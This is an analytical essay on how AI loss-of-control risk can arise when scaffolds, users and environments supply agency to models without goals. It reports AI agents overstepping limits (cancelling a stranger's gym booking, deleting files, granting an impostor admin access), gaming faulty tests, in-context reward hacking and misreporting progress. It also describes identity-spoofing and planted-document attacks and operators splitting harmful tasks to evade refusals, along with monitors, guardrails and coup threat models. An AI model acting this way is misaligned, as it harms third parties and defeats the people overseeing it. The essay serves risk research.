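Shared reliance on one AI model is dangerous because it can make backups fail together. Suppose a region can get its medical supplies from any of three distributors, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given week. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same week is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose all three use the same model, which has a 1% chance each week of an error that stops every distributor using it. The chance that all three fail is then at least one in a hundred, which is ten thousand times higher.

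In a fault tree of the original system, supplies stop only if distributors A, B and C all fail, so the only minimal cut set is {A, B, C}. The shared model adds a second minimal cut set, {M}, whose single event is an error by the model. That error need not involve any ingredient of agency. The model might misread a date or misjudge demand.

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which Chin mentions, had some of these features. After one very large sell order, high-frequency trading algorithms also began to sell, and US stock markets lost almost $1 trillion in value before rebounding, all in less than half an hour. The algorithms had narrow tasks and did not need long-term plans. Automated trading had spread over years before the crash. Chin offers the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, though it fits this mechanism at least as well.

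The rebound also shows that the precedent was far from a permanent catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that even a widespread infrastructure failure isn't an existential outcome by itself, because people may survive, repair the damage and change the systems that failed. A long failure of electricity and food distribution could plausibly kill millions, but it would end human influence for good only if the survivors could never rebuild, and the accident alone gives no reason why they couldn't. Gradual disempowerment does give a reason, since institutions that no longer need people have little incentive to return influence to them.

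The table compares what the two mechanisms need.

| Ingredient | Gradual disempowerment | Accident through shared reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | only goals that people assign | not needed |
| Planning | needed for many of the jobs that AI takes over | not needed |
| Persistence | needed for some of those jobs | not needed |
| Self-initiation | not needed | not needed |
| Capability | high, across most kinds of work | enough for many organizations to rely on the system |
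| Affordances | wide authority, spread over many systems | a role in essential services, perhaps only as an adviser |

### Power as the common factor

Michael Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) goes further, and argues that the fundamental danger is the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) confers, whether people or out-of-control machines use it. Nielsen defines ASI as systems that outperform people in most domains and can also act in the physical world. He doesn't deny that an ASI could go rogue, and he rejects the reading that the real worry is misuse, though misuse is one way the power could do harm.

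The argument rests on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis. This is the idea that there may be a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill most or all of humanity. Nobody knows of one yet. Nielsen's candidates include mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones. Some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognize them. If such recipes exist, an ASI that speeds up science could find within a few years what might otherwise take centuries.

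This view directly challenges the hope that an AI without goals would be safe. Nielsen argues that deep knowledge of the world always has both good and bad uses. Quantum mechanics helped to produce modern medicine and semiconductors, but also nuclear weapons. A system like Bengio's Scientist AI would supply that kind of knowledge. Because it has no goals, it would not use a dangerous discovery itself, but people still could.

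Nielsen's view also has a conjunctive side. Let W be the destructive power that ASI makes available, R its use by a rogue machine and H its use by people. Then

catastrophe = (W and R) or (W and H) = W and (R or H).

Removing the machine's goals blocks R but not H, and only removing W blocks both. The formula has the same form as the one for the two takeover stories, but here the shared factor is power rather than planning. It doesn't fully cover the two mechanisms above, gradual disempowerment and infrastructure accidents, because both can happen without anyone using a newly discovered weapon.

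Nielsen thinks the best reply is that institutions will respond to dangers as they appear, as governments did when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Nielsen expects this to work well in the short term but fears that ASI will eventually increase destructive power faster than institutions can adapt. How seriously to take this fear depends on whether a recipe for ruin exists and how hard it would be to defend against. Nielsen concedes that arguments about ASI still rely on toy models.

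### Which outcome is at stake?

A defender of the conjunctive view can accept all of this and reply that it is irrelevant. Bengio and colleagues claimed that removing one pillar would mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk. A deliberately started epidemic and a breakdown of the food supply are different harms, so they don't refute that claim.

This reply succeeds against the accident and against much of Nielsen's argument. It is weaker against gradual disempowerment, which can have the same result as a takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three ways humanity could lose its future: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have no influence over the course of civilization and no realistic way to regain it. An AI that seizes power could cause permanent disempowerment in a week, and companies and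 governments that replace people could cause it over decades.

Chin applies the term "loss of control" to both the sudden and the gradual form, which hides the difference between them. Gradual disempowerment is a full case if the term means that humanity can no longer direct its own future. If it means instead that AIs act against human wishes and nobody can stop them, gradual disempowerment is at most a partial case, because each AI may be following its instructions.

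Let T be a takeover by an AI for its own ends, G gradual disempowerment and E the permanent loss of human influence. Leaving other routes aside,

E = T or G.

Every minimal cut set for T may contain an AI with lasting aims of its own, but those for G need not. Such aims can therefore be necessary for T without being necessary for E. Two people who seem to disagree about whether an AI without goals is safe may simply have chosen different top events for their fault trees.

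The choice affects any estimate of risk. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total probability of a permanent loss into two parts, one for losses that involve a civilization-scale catastrophe and one for losses without it:

P(loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(loss given catastrophe) + P(loss without catastrophe).

Suppose, for illustration, that the three probabilities on the right are 10%, 20% and 3%. The total is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.03, or 5%. A safeguard that prevented every such catastrophe but left the gradual route unchanged would reduce the total to 3%. An analyst who considered only catastrophes would report that the risk had fallen from 2% to zero.

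Even with agreement on the outcome, it would still be unclear whether AI that only answers questions could make people dispensable. If people still weigh its answers and carry out the decisions themselves, companies and armies will need them. If they approve whatever it recommends, like the employees in Sotala's example who are afraid to contradict the company's adviser, they will keep their jobs but have little influence left.

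## What scaffolds supply, and why the whole deployment may have to be judged

An AI that only answers questions can become part of a system that acts, and a third view of AI risk is based on this possibility. Its proponents can accept that a takeover requires several ingredients of agency together, but they look for them in the whole deployed system. On this view, a model without goals is safe only if nobody builds goals into the software around it.

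For this reason, Chan and colleagues doubt that testing a model before release is enough. Such tests can't account for the ways users and companies may later make the model better at pursuing goals, by fine-tuning it, connecting it to tools or structuring the calls made to it.

### Building an agent around a model that only answers

Imagine a model that receives a question, returns a probability, and keeps nothing between calls. A shop owner asks how likely a new electricity tariff is to lower the shop's bill, and the model answers 40%. The owner then adds five parts without changing the model.

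1. The owner writes a goal into every prompt, which is to lower the electricity bill. Goal-directedness has appeared, though so far only as a standard for judging answers, and a person supplied it.
2. A loop asks what an agent with this goal might do next, collects several courses of action and asks how likely each is to succeed. If the tariff has a 40% chance, dimming the lights 55% and replacing the freezer 70%, the loop picks the freezer. Planning has appeared. The scaffold supplied the comparison and the model supplied the predictions.
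3. The scaffold records in a file what it tried and what happened, and copies the file into the next prompt. Persistence has appeared, and the scaffold supplied it.
4. The owner hands over the passwords to the shop's email and bank accounts, and the scaffold turns the model's answers into messages and payments. Affordances have appeared. They came from the owner, through the scaffold.
5. A timer starts the loop at six every morning. Self-initiation has appeared, and the scaffold supplied it, although the owner had to set the timer once.

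The finished system reaches even Dung's higher grade of goal-directedness, because it ranks outcomes, predicts which actions lead to them and chooses the best. But the model itself has no more preference for a low bill than it did at the start.

Bengio and colleagues warn that their own Scientist AI could be converted in much the same way, deliberately or by accident. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, and have a scaffold carry out the answers. If the scaffold also fed back new observations, the system might become aware of its own situation. They also note that a language model trained only to predict text can be used the same way, because if a prompt contains a goal, the model writes what a person with that goal would presumably have written.

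Their main safeguard is another copy of the Scientist AI, which checks each question and answer. If it estimates a probability of harm above a set threshold, the system withholds the answer. This guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, or that AI might get around it. Bengio and colleagues don't expect technical measures to be enough, so they also call for legislation and international treaties.

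The guardrail helps against careless users, but a thief who copies the model can build the loop without it. It may also miss a harmful plan if it checks each question separately. For example, a question about a warehouse's locks and another about its guards' working hours might both pass, although the answers together would help a burglar.

### Assistants that start work on their own

Technology companies now sell self-initiation as a convenience. OpenAI offers personal assistants called Dots that "find ways to help before you ask", according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. A Dot might find that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and look up the shop's price-match policy. Users can also give a Dot a standing assignment, such as watching an internet bill, and it will later start work without a new request, even after the user closes the app,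 as Keverenge (2026) explains in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

In December 2026 OpenAI extended Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and turned them on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, presents the move as competition with Meta, which had launched its own agent, Muse, in September. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, Muse turns long-term goals into plans and learns from conversations. Foroudian (2026) reports in *Meta Muse* that it also keeps working while its user is offline. Muse therefore combines planning, persistence and self-initiation with goals that its user supplies.

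For safety, both companies rely on limiting their agents' affordances. A Dot asks for approval before it starts a refund request, and subscribers in the US can approve its purchases through a digital wallet. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) describes a separate agent called Sentinel, which is meant to stop Muse from doing anything online that its user hasn't approved.

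Such limits get harder to maintain as agents deal with more people. OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses, so people other than their owners may soon be able to write to them.

### Six agents with memories and email accounts

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement in *Agents of Chaos*, using six agents set up with OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and permission to run any command. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to break them.

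OpenClaw supplied persistence through text files. It copied the agent's instructions into every prompt, and it kept a long-term memory file and daily logs. The agents could edit all these files, including their own instructions. For self-initiation, OpenClaw prompted each agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist and deal with anything that needed attention, which it called a "heartbeat". It could also run jobs at set times.

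Shapira and colleagues describe eleven main cases and five more in which the agents withstood an attack. At least four of the failures depended on the scaffold.

In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking a file. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. The researcher also told Ash and another agent to answer each other's messages. Shapira and colleagues write that this exchange lasted at least nine days, but the study's website, also called *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026), gives a figure of about an hour. Either way, a chatbot without scheduled jobs or access to a command line could not have left programs running after the conversation.

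In another case, a researcher who owned neither of two agents asked each to remember all their conversations. Each agent kept a file that grew with every exchange. The researcher then sent about ten emails with attachments of roughly 10 megabytes, which overloaded the email server, and neither agent warned its owner.

In the most damaging case, a researcher changed their Discord name to that of Ash's owner. Ash detected the trick in their existing channel because the account number had stayed the same. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash accepted the false identity because it had no record of the earlier conversation. It deleted its memory files and gave the researcher administrative access. More persistence between channels would have helped prevent the attack.

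Persistence made a fourth attack possible. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and save a link to it in memory. The document was on a website where the researcher could change it at any time. The researcher later added invented holidays with special rules, which Ash followed when reminded of the date. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash tried to get other agents to shut down.

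Other failures had less to do with memory or scheduling. An agent called Jarvis refused to give a researcher a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but sent the entire email containing the number when asked for the email. Jarvis needed mailbox access to send the email, but the poor judgment came from the model.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, not how often they do. They didn't repeat the attacks on agents without memory or scheduled jobs, so the evidence that a failure depended on the scaffold comes from tracing how it happened. That evidence is persuasive when the attack worked through a particular file, but it doesn't show how much safer the agents would have been without that file.

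A case outside the laboratory shows how several suppliers can contribute to one harm. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, recount how an Australian man asked an OpenClaw agent running on Claude whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the gym's booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the first person in the queue. The man told it to undo the change, but it couldn't.

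Lu and Bengio divide the causes between the model, which chose an unacceptable way to reach the goal, and the system around it. The agent could use functions that the gym's website didn't show to customers, and the booking software failed to enforce its own rules. A test of the model alone could have revealed a willingness to push ahead of other people, but it couldn't have shown that this gym's booking system would make that possible.

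### What a scaffold can't supply

A defender of the first view might object that this software adds little if the model is incompetent. A timer that starts a model every morning can't make the model good at running a business.

*Agents of Chaos* offers some support for this objection. The agents could have written a list of steps into their checklist and worked through it at each heartbeat, but they did so rarely or never. They usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own. The heartbeats and scheduled jobs were unreliable at first, which may explain part of this. But even after repairing the setup, Shapira and colleagues saw no such independent work without explicit instructions.

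The objection holds for capability and good planning, but not for the other ingredients. Anyone can supply a goal with a sentence, persistence with a file, self-initiation with a timer and affordances with a password. Planning is harder to supply because the scaffold can only compare the model's predictions. If the model in the shop owner's system badly overestimated the savings from a new freezer, the loop would choose the wrong plan every time.

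Even this protection is incomplete, because a scaffold can raise the same model's success rate. If the model has a 90% chance of completing each step of a 20-step plan, it has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of completing the whole plan. If the scaffold detects every failure and lets the model try once more, the chance rises to 99% for each step and about 82% for the whole plan. This works only if the scaffold can detect a failure, the failure does no lasting damage and the model doesn't repeat its mistake. Retrying would not help with a step that the model cannot do at all.

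Incompetence can also be dangerous in itself. A researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher pressed it for a solution and approved a drastic one, Ash wiped its own email setup, which its owner then had to reinstall. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents could take actions that called for far more understanding than they had, and that better scaffolding alone may not close this gap. Incompetence makes a model less likely to take over, but more likely to cause accidents if people give it wide affordances anyway. The protection against takeover also lasts only until an operator puts a better model into the same scaffold.

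### Do scaffolds make models less safe?

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether every scaffold weakens a model's safety, as the cases so far might suggest. The test used six models and four sets of questions, which measured social bias, truthfulness, agreement with the user, and refusal of harmless requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. A ReAct scaffold alternates reasoning with tool use, a multi-agent scaffold adds a round of review, and a map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts for separate calls and then combines the answers.

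| Arrangement | Safe answers, all models and questions |
|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% |
| ReAct | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% |

These figures come from 60,112 scored answers. The first two scaffolds made almost no difference on average, and both effects were within the 2-percentage-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance as negligible. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points.

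Much of that drop seems to have come from a change in question format. Most questions were multiple choice, but the map-reduce scaffold usually left out the answer options when it divided them up. The separate calls then treated each question as open-ended, and a final call had to turn their answers back into a choice. Gringras restored the options for five models on 200 questions about bias and truthfulness. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 through map-reduce, and 186 through map-reduce with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss in four of the models, but none in Llama 4. These percentages don't measure the effect of format exactly, because restoring the options also changed the instructions to the separate calls.

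In another experiment, Gringras asked the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On the three safety tests included, the models scored about 5 to 20 points higher when the questions were open-ended. Part of this gap may be due to scoring, since a program marked the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open-ended ones. A company could therefore mistake a change of format for a change in its model's safety.

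The averages also hide large differences between models. On questions that tested whether a model would agree with the user, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points but raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each combination of model and scaffold needs its own test. These results support judging the deployed system, but they contradict the assumption that a scaffold always makes a model less safe.

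The study is less informative about catastrophic risk. The only tools in its ReAct scaffold were a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, and no question required an agent to work for days or control an account. It mainly tested the effects of changing how software puts questions to a model. A scaffold that supplies missing ingredients of agency could have much larger effects, in either direction.

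### Agency in code that people can read

If a useful system needs agency, it may be safer to put that agency in the scaffold on purpose. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make this case for LawZero's design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They worry most about implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that training produces without a designer specifying it. They therefore want the model, which they call the Predictor, to only estimate probabilities, and they would put any agency the system needs in "explicit, auditable scaffolding code". The Predictor also checks the scaffold's proposed actions.

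Nobody can reliably read a goal from a network's weights, but in the shop owner's system the goal is a sentence, the memory is a file and the rule for choosing a plan is a few lines of code. A developer who deletes the timer knows that it is gone, so the proposal helps with a problem for the first view, which was how developers could tell that they had removed an ingredient.

The check on actions compares the risk of acting with the risk of holding back. Let p be the probability of harm if the system acts and q the probability if it doesn't. The system holds back if

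ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q)) > α,

where α is a threshold that people choose. Suppose α is 1. An action that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 3% scores about 1.12, so the system rejects it. But an action that raises it from 30% to 50% scores only about 0.85 and passes, although it adds ten times as many percentage points. The choice of threshold therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the predictions.

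The gym case is a useful test of the proposal. The man's goal was explicit and readable, but the harm came from the means the agent found, which appeared nowhere in the request. Readable goals would not have prevented this, but a good check before each action might have, since it isn't hard to predict that cancelling a stranger's reservation will harm the stranger.

Readable text also protects people only if somebody reads it and controls who can change it. OpenClaw kept its agents' instructions in text files, but the agents could rewrite them, and Ash's "constitution" was on a website that an outsider controlled. LawZero could avoid this weakness by locking the files and forbidding links to pages that outsiders can edit. The study is more evidence against careless versions of the idea than against the idea itself, especially as its agents ran on ordinary language models without a Predictor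 to check them.

It also matters what the scaffold uses the Predictor to predict. If the scaffold uses it to predict the probable results of a particular action, the scaffold's code chooses what to do by a rule that people can inspect. But when the Predictor is used to predict what a skilled agent would do next, much of the choice is made within the prediction. The predicted agent might want to avoid being switched off, and the scaffold would then carry out steps that serve this aim even though the Predictor itself has no such aim. Both scaffolds could be equally short and easy to read.

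In 2026, Bengio and colleagues offered a mathematical bound, under stated assumptions, on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They say explicitly that the bound does not cover the safety of agentic scaffolds that people build on top of the Predictor, misuse, or malicious instructions hidden in the material the system reads. Agency is plausibly safer in code than in a network, particularly because it is easier to find and remove there, but the bound doesn't establish that an agent built this way is safe.

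With the scaffold in place, the whole system has goals and plans, and it may also have memory and a timer. LawZero then relies on the check instead of on a missing ingredient, so Lu and Bengio add further controls around the Predictor. These include independent verification, limits on permissions, and a monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel, which makes it hard for the agent to detect or influence the monitor.

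They also argue that the boundary of what people must assess is relative. It may include only a model, an agent with its own scaffold and guardrails, or a larger system in which that agent is one component. A sensible boundary would include everything that can supply a missing ingredient, but that boundary is hard to draw once agents can write to one another. For example, an agent without a timer can still start work every morning if another agent emails it at six.

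## What people and the environment supply

That six o'clock email could come from a person instead of another agent. People can also give a system a goal, a memory or a password without writing any software, and files, web pages and other people's reactions can have similar effects. Developers don't build these sources into the product, so they can't remove them from it.

### Operators who bring the goal

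In misuse, a person decides what to achieve and when to start, and the system contributes skill. Misuse can therefore happen even if the model has no goals of its own, though it still requires capability, affordances and a system that follows instructions.

Removing a model's goals may even make it easier to misuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that reliably refuses them behaves as if it preferred some outcomes to others. A system with no preferences would need a separate check to stop such requests, which is one reason Bengio and colleagues add a guardrail to their Scientist AI.

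Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real case in which people and a model divided the work. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful of them.

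| Part of the campaign | Supplier |
|---|---|
| Choosing targets and deciding to start | people |
| Dividing the work into tasks and tracking progress | a scaffold that the group built |
| Most of the technical work, including sorting stolen data | Claude |
| Approving the move to a more serious stage | people |
| Deciding which data to take | people, after Claude's analysis |

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter account of the case, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one stage, Claude worked for one to four hours, and an operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. The system also kept its records across sessions spanning several days, so the operators didn't have to reconstruct earlier work.

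The percentages measure effort, not how necessary each contribution was. People did a small part of the work, but the attack would not have happened if they had not chosen targets. Anthropic inferred the shares from the pace and volume of activity and could see only how the group used Claude. If the operators did much of their planning elsewhere, the human share was larger than Anthropic estimated.

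Claude's training against harmful behaviour did not stop the campaign. The operators said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Their sustained activity eventually led to their detection, so monitoring a series of requests can reveal what checking each one misses.

In Anthropic's account, the purpose of the campaign came entirely from people. A model without lasting goals could have done the same work if it was as capable and as easy to deceive. Claude's mistakes were more of an obstacle, because it sometimes overstated its findings or invented login details, and the operators had to check its results.

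### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

A small group could also use AI to take control of a country, which some researchers call an AI-enabled coup. The group again supplies the goal and the decision to start. AI replaces the people whose cooperation a coup normally requires, such as soldiers, police officers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues treat these people's ability to refuse orders as a protection that gradual automation would weaken, and the leaders of a coup would deliberately exploit its absence.

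Suppose a plot needs ten officials, and each independently has a 90% chance of cooperating. The probability that all ten cooperate is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If obedient AI systems replace eight of them, the probability rises to 0.9², or 81%. Real officials influence one another, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why the number of people who can refuse matters.

An AI with no aims of its own could still cause a catastrophe by carrying out someone else's. If it seized a country on a leader's orders and handed control to that leader, it would have done exactly what its operator wanted, but almost everyone else in the country would have lost their influence.

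Removing the AI's goals would still prevent one kind of catastrophe, in which an AI with hidden goals helps people stage a coup and then keeps the power for itself. The plotters would have to trust AI systems with weapons or security forces, and secrecy would limit how thoroughly anyone else could inspect those systems. An AI-enabled coup could therefore increase the risk of an AI takeover as well as being dangerous in itself.

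The argument is about future systems that could run a security force with little human help. The espionage campaign is weak evidence for it, because it shows a few people directing a lot of skilled work but doesn't show whether they could keep control of a country afterwards.

### Users who carry text from chat to chat

Spies and plotters know what they want from an AI. Other people supply an ingredient of agency without any intention of building an agent.

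*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model keeps nothing between calls, so the user must put any information from an earlier call into the new prompt. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists three places where a chatbot's apparent memory can be. The weights hold a compressed record of the training data, the current prompt holds the conversation, and outside stores hold documents or user profiles that the product can copy into later prompts. A user who saves text from one chat and pastes it into another does by hand what a product with an outside store does automatically.

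In Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), this habit sustains "Spiral Personas". From about April 2025, many ChatGPT 4o users reported that their chatbot had "awakened" as a character, often one preoccupied with spirals and its own self-awareness. Users posted these characters' writings on Reddit and copied messages between characters so that they could talk to each other. They also shared "seeds", prompts meant to evoke such a persona in a new chat, and "spores", collections of text that define a particular persona so that it can reappear later.

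Suppose a user asks a chatbot to describe its character, saves the description and closes the chat. The next day the user pastes it into a new chat, perhaps with another company's model. The new model continues the character because the prompt describes it, so the persona has persistence even though neither model remembers anything. The user also supplies self-initiation by opening the new chat, and affordances by posting what the model writes. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes a Reddit post in which a persona called Nexis claims to have written the post itself, but a person had to publish it.

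The evidence that people do this is strong, because the posts, seeds and guides to making spores are public. Lopez also tried a few seeds, and about half produced a persona of the right kind, even with the newer ChatGPT 5.

The evidence is much weaker on how common the behaviour is and what causes it. Lopez looked for cases by hand among hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts, so the sample leaves out people who never posted about their chatbot. Few full transcripts were available, so it is often unclear how much the user had encouraged the persona. On 10 April, OpenAI also gave ChatGPT a memory of past chats, which users said contributed to the behaviour. Lopez notes that the surge seems to have begun earlier, but the product may still have supplied some of the continuity. CivAI's account adds little independent support, since it describes the seeds in almost the same words as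 Lopez.

It is also uncertain whether the personas have goals. Lopez thinks the most likely explanation is that text becomes more common when it happens to make people spread it, as a parasite can spread without intending to. A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, notes that the parasite comparison has so far been mostly descriptive and examines what it predicts. One reader of Lopez objected that the users may believe they are helping a sentient being in trouble, in which case their behaviour needs no special explanation.

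On any of these accounts, the persona's text outlasts the chat. A chain letter has no aims, yet it can circulate for decades if enough readers copy it. So when users keep a persona going, that is only weak evidence that the model has a lasting aim, but it does show that a model without memory can still be part of something that lasts.

### Trails and files as memory

Text can also remain in the environment without anybody carrying it. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, define an "artifact" as an observation that guarantees that another observation came before it. Their example is a reader who folds the corner of a page to mark a place in a book. When the reader later sees the folded corner, they know the page was once unfolded, so they don't need to remember it.

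They prove that an artifact reduces the amount of history an agent has to store. Let H be a history of m observations, at least one of them an artifact. Then a shorter history H′ with m − 1 observations exists such that

I(next observation; H) = I(next observation; H′),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Nothing useful for predicting the next observation is lost.

Martin and colleagues also ran experiments with simple agents that learned to find a goal in a 13-by-13 grid. Some agents could see the shortest path marked on the grid. Such an agent with 16 adjustable weights per action earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no visible path. Without a path, this type of agent needed at least 256 weights per action to reach the goal.

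In another experiment, each agent's movements left a trail that gradually faded. Agents that could see the trail and had 256 weights per action did at least as well as larger agents that could not see one. The agents were rewarded only for reaching the goal, not for leaving a record or using it.

These agents are far simpler than language models, and Martin and colleagues measure memory by the number of weights an agent can adjust, which isn't the same as carrying notes between sessions. Fixed landmarks also helped some of the agents, even though the landmarks didn't record where an agent had been, so part of the benefit may come from telling places apart.

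Suppose a scaffold deletes a language model agent's memory every midnight. In the morning the agent can still find a half-written report, replies to its emails and its own comments in a program. From these it could work out what it had been doing and continue. To prevent this, a developer would have to keep the agent away from its earlier work, which would make the agent useless for most long projects.

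Stored text can pass on tone as well as facts. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* that summaries of a hostile discussion could make later agents more hostile even when an automatic detector rated the summaries harmless.

### When output returns as input

A feedback loop forms when a model's output changes something and the result goes into its next prompt. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an early test of this by Pan and colleagues (2024). GPT-4 ran a Twitter account with the task of increasing engagement, and its tweets became more toxic as it revised them. In another task, an agent based on GPT-3.5 tried to delete protected files to finish its work. Pan and colleagues called this in-context reward hacking. Over repeated attempts, and without any change to its weights, a model gets better at the stated task while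 causing side effects that the user didn't want.

Wan and colleagues repeated the Twitter test with four models. They also tested a safeguard in which the model lists specific safety rules for its task, then generates, revises and compares several candidate outputs.

| Model | Runs in which toxicity rose | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 42.9% |
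| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0% | 52.6% |

If toxicity only drifted at random, it would rise in about half of the runs, so the figure for GPT-3.5 is much less striking than the others. With the safeguard, no model showed a statistically significant upward trend. The models are old by now, and the test doesn't show how real readers would have shaped the outcome, because GPT-3.5 judged how engaging the tweets were.

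In these tests, a person supplied the goal of attracting attention, and the loop let the model get better at it. The model didn't have to predict which tweet would do best, because it had the scores of its earlier tweets. This trial and error can replace some planning, but the trials may do damage.

Newer evidence comes from programming. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to improve a program over several rounds using the results of automatic tests, some of which they had deliberately made wrong. In one example, a model first wrote a program that passed both of the correct visible tests and all 16 hidden ones. When the environment reported that the program had failed a wrong test, the model changed the program to pass it, and the new version failed most of the hidden tests.

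In that example, the person wanted a correct program, but the feedback led the model to satisfy a faulty test instead. Chen and colleagues saw such behaviour in both open-weight and proprietary models. Training on examples with wrong tests made the models more robust but did not eliminate the problem. Even if a developer removed every lasting goal from a model, the environment could therefore still redirect it within a single task.

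*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) examines systems that feed a model's output back into its prompt. It concludes that their stability depends on the rule for updating memory and any new text that enters the loop, as well as on the model. The same model can therefore be stable in one loop and drift in another.

Some loops arise by mistake. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports a search of real agent software for loops that could run forever. Of the problems it found, 47 (69.1%) involved unlimited retries, tool calls or conversations between agents. One program would keep asking a model for a plan until it received an acceptable one, even if the model only ever returned unusable plans. A missing line of code was enough to keep the system acting without a new request, though the likely damage is a large bill or an overloaded service, which is well short of catastrophe.

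### Groups of simple agents

Another agent's output can complete the loop as well. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, argue that a group of agents can have more agency than any of its members. They attribute "functional agency" to a system that meets three conditions:

1. It uses information from its environment to choose actions that serve an objective.
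2. It represents how actions are related to outcomes.
3. It changes its behaviour when that relationship changes, so that it continues to make progress.

A thermostat fails the third condition because its rule for switching on the heating is fixed. A language model meets all three to a limited degree, since it learned which responses tend to follow which prompts and can adapt to its context. Humans meet them more fully because they can imagine alternatives and revise their strategies.

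The definition concerns freedom to choose the means to a given goal, but two agents together can also have some freedom to choose goals. Suppose a person asks one agent to organize a conference, and that agent tells another to find a cheap venue. Each agent only works out how to do what it was told, but the second agent's goal came from the first, so the pair set one of its own subgoals. If the second agent delegates part of the search to a third, and so on, the person's original request constrains each new subgoal less and less.

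Finding a venue differs from the lasting aims that Carlsmith's account of takeover requires, because it still serves the person's request and ends with the task. A long chain could produce harmful subgoals without producing any agent that wants power for itself. A lasting aim would be harder to rule out if the agents also kept shared records and continued to assign each other work after the conference.

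Miehling and colleagues support their argument mostly with work on human and animal cognition, and they don't test a group of agents against its individual members. They also say that designers have to provide the conditions for greater agency to emerge. A thousand weak models connected together could make a thousand times as many mistakes as one.

Some evidence suggests that agents shape one another over time. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) analyzes Chirper, a social network whose members are all AI agents, and finds that their posts became easier for a detector to identify as AI-written. The study suggests that the agents reinforced each other's style. Tests of each agent alone might miss a shared style like this, although it is far from a shared goal.

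People may not be able to read every message in a group of AI agents, so they might have another AI read them. That would add one more agent whose behaviour people have to judge. A limit on how many times agents can pass on a task is easier to check, although it would also restrict useful delegation.

### When people can break the chain

Unlike a timer, a person who supplies an ingredient can refuse, tire or get caught. A defender of the conjunctive view could therefore argue that a system that depends on people for its goals or memory is slower and easier to interrupt than one that has its own.

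Several cases support this. Anthropic banned the spies' accounts as it identified them over ten days. Some of the users Lopez describes stopped promoting their chatbot's persona, most often after it told them a lie that was too obvious. Activity also fell noticeably in August 2025, around the time OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT 4o. However, users campaigned for the model's return and OpenAI restored it within days, so the people in the chain had become a reason to keep the system running.

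Human involvement offers the most protection when a harm needs repeated help, the helpers understand what they are helping with, and somebody can see them doing it. Anthropic could cut off the spies only because they used Claude through the company's service instead of running a downloaded model on their own computers.

Relying on people also slows a system down less than it may seem. An operator who spends ten minutes approving each stage of an attack could approve 48 stages in an eight-hour day, while AI systems do hours of work on each. Checking the AI's false claims takes longer, but will take less time as models become more reliable.

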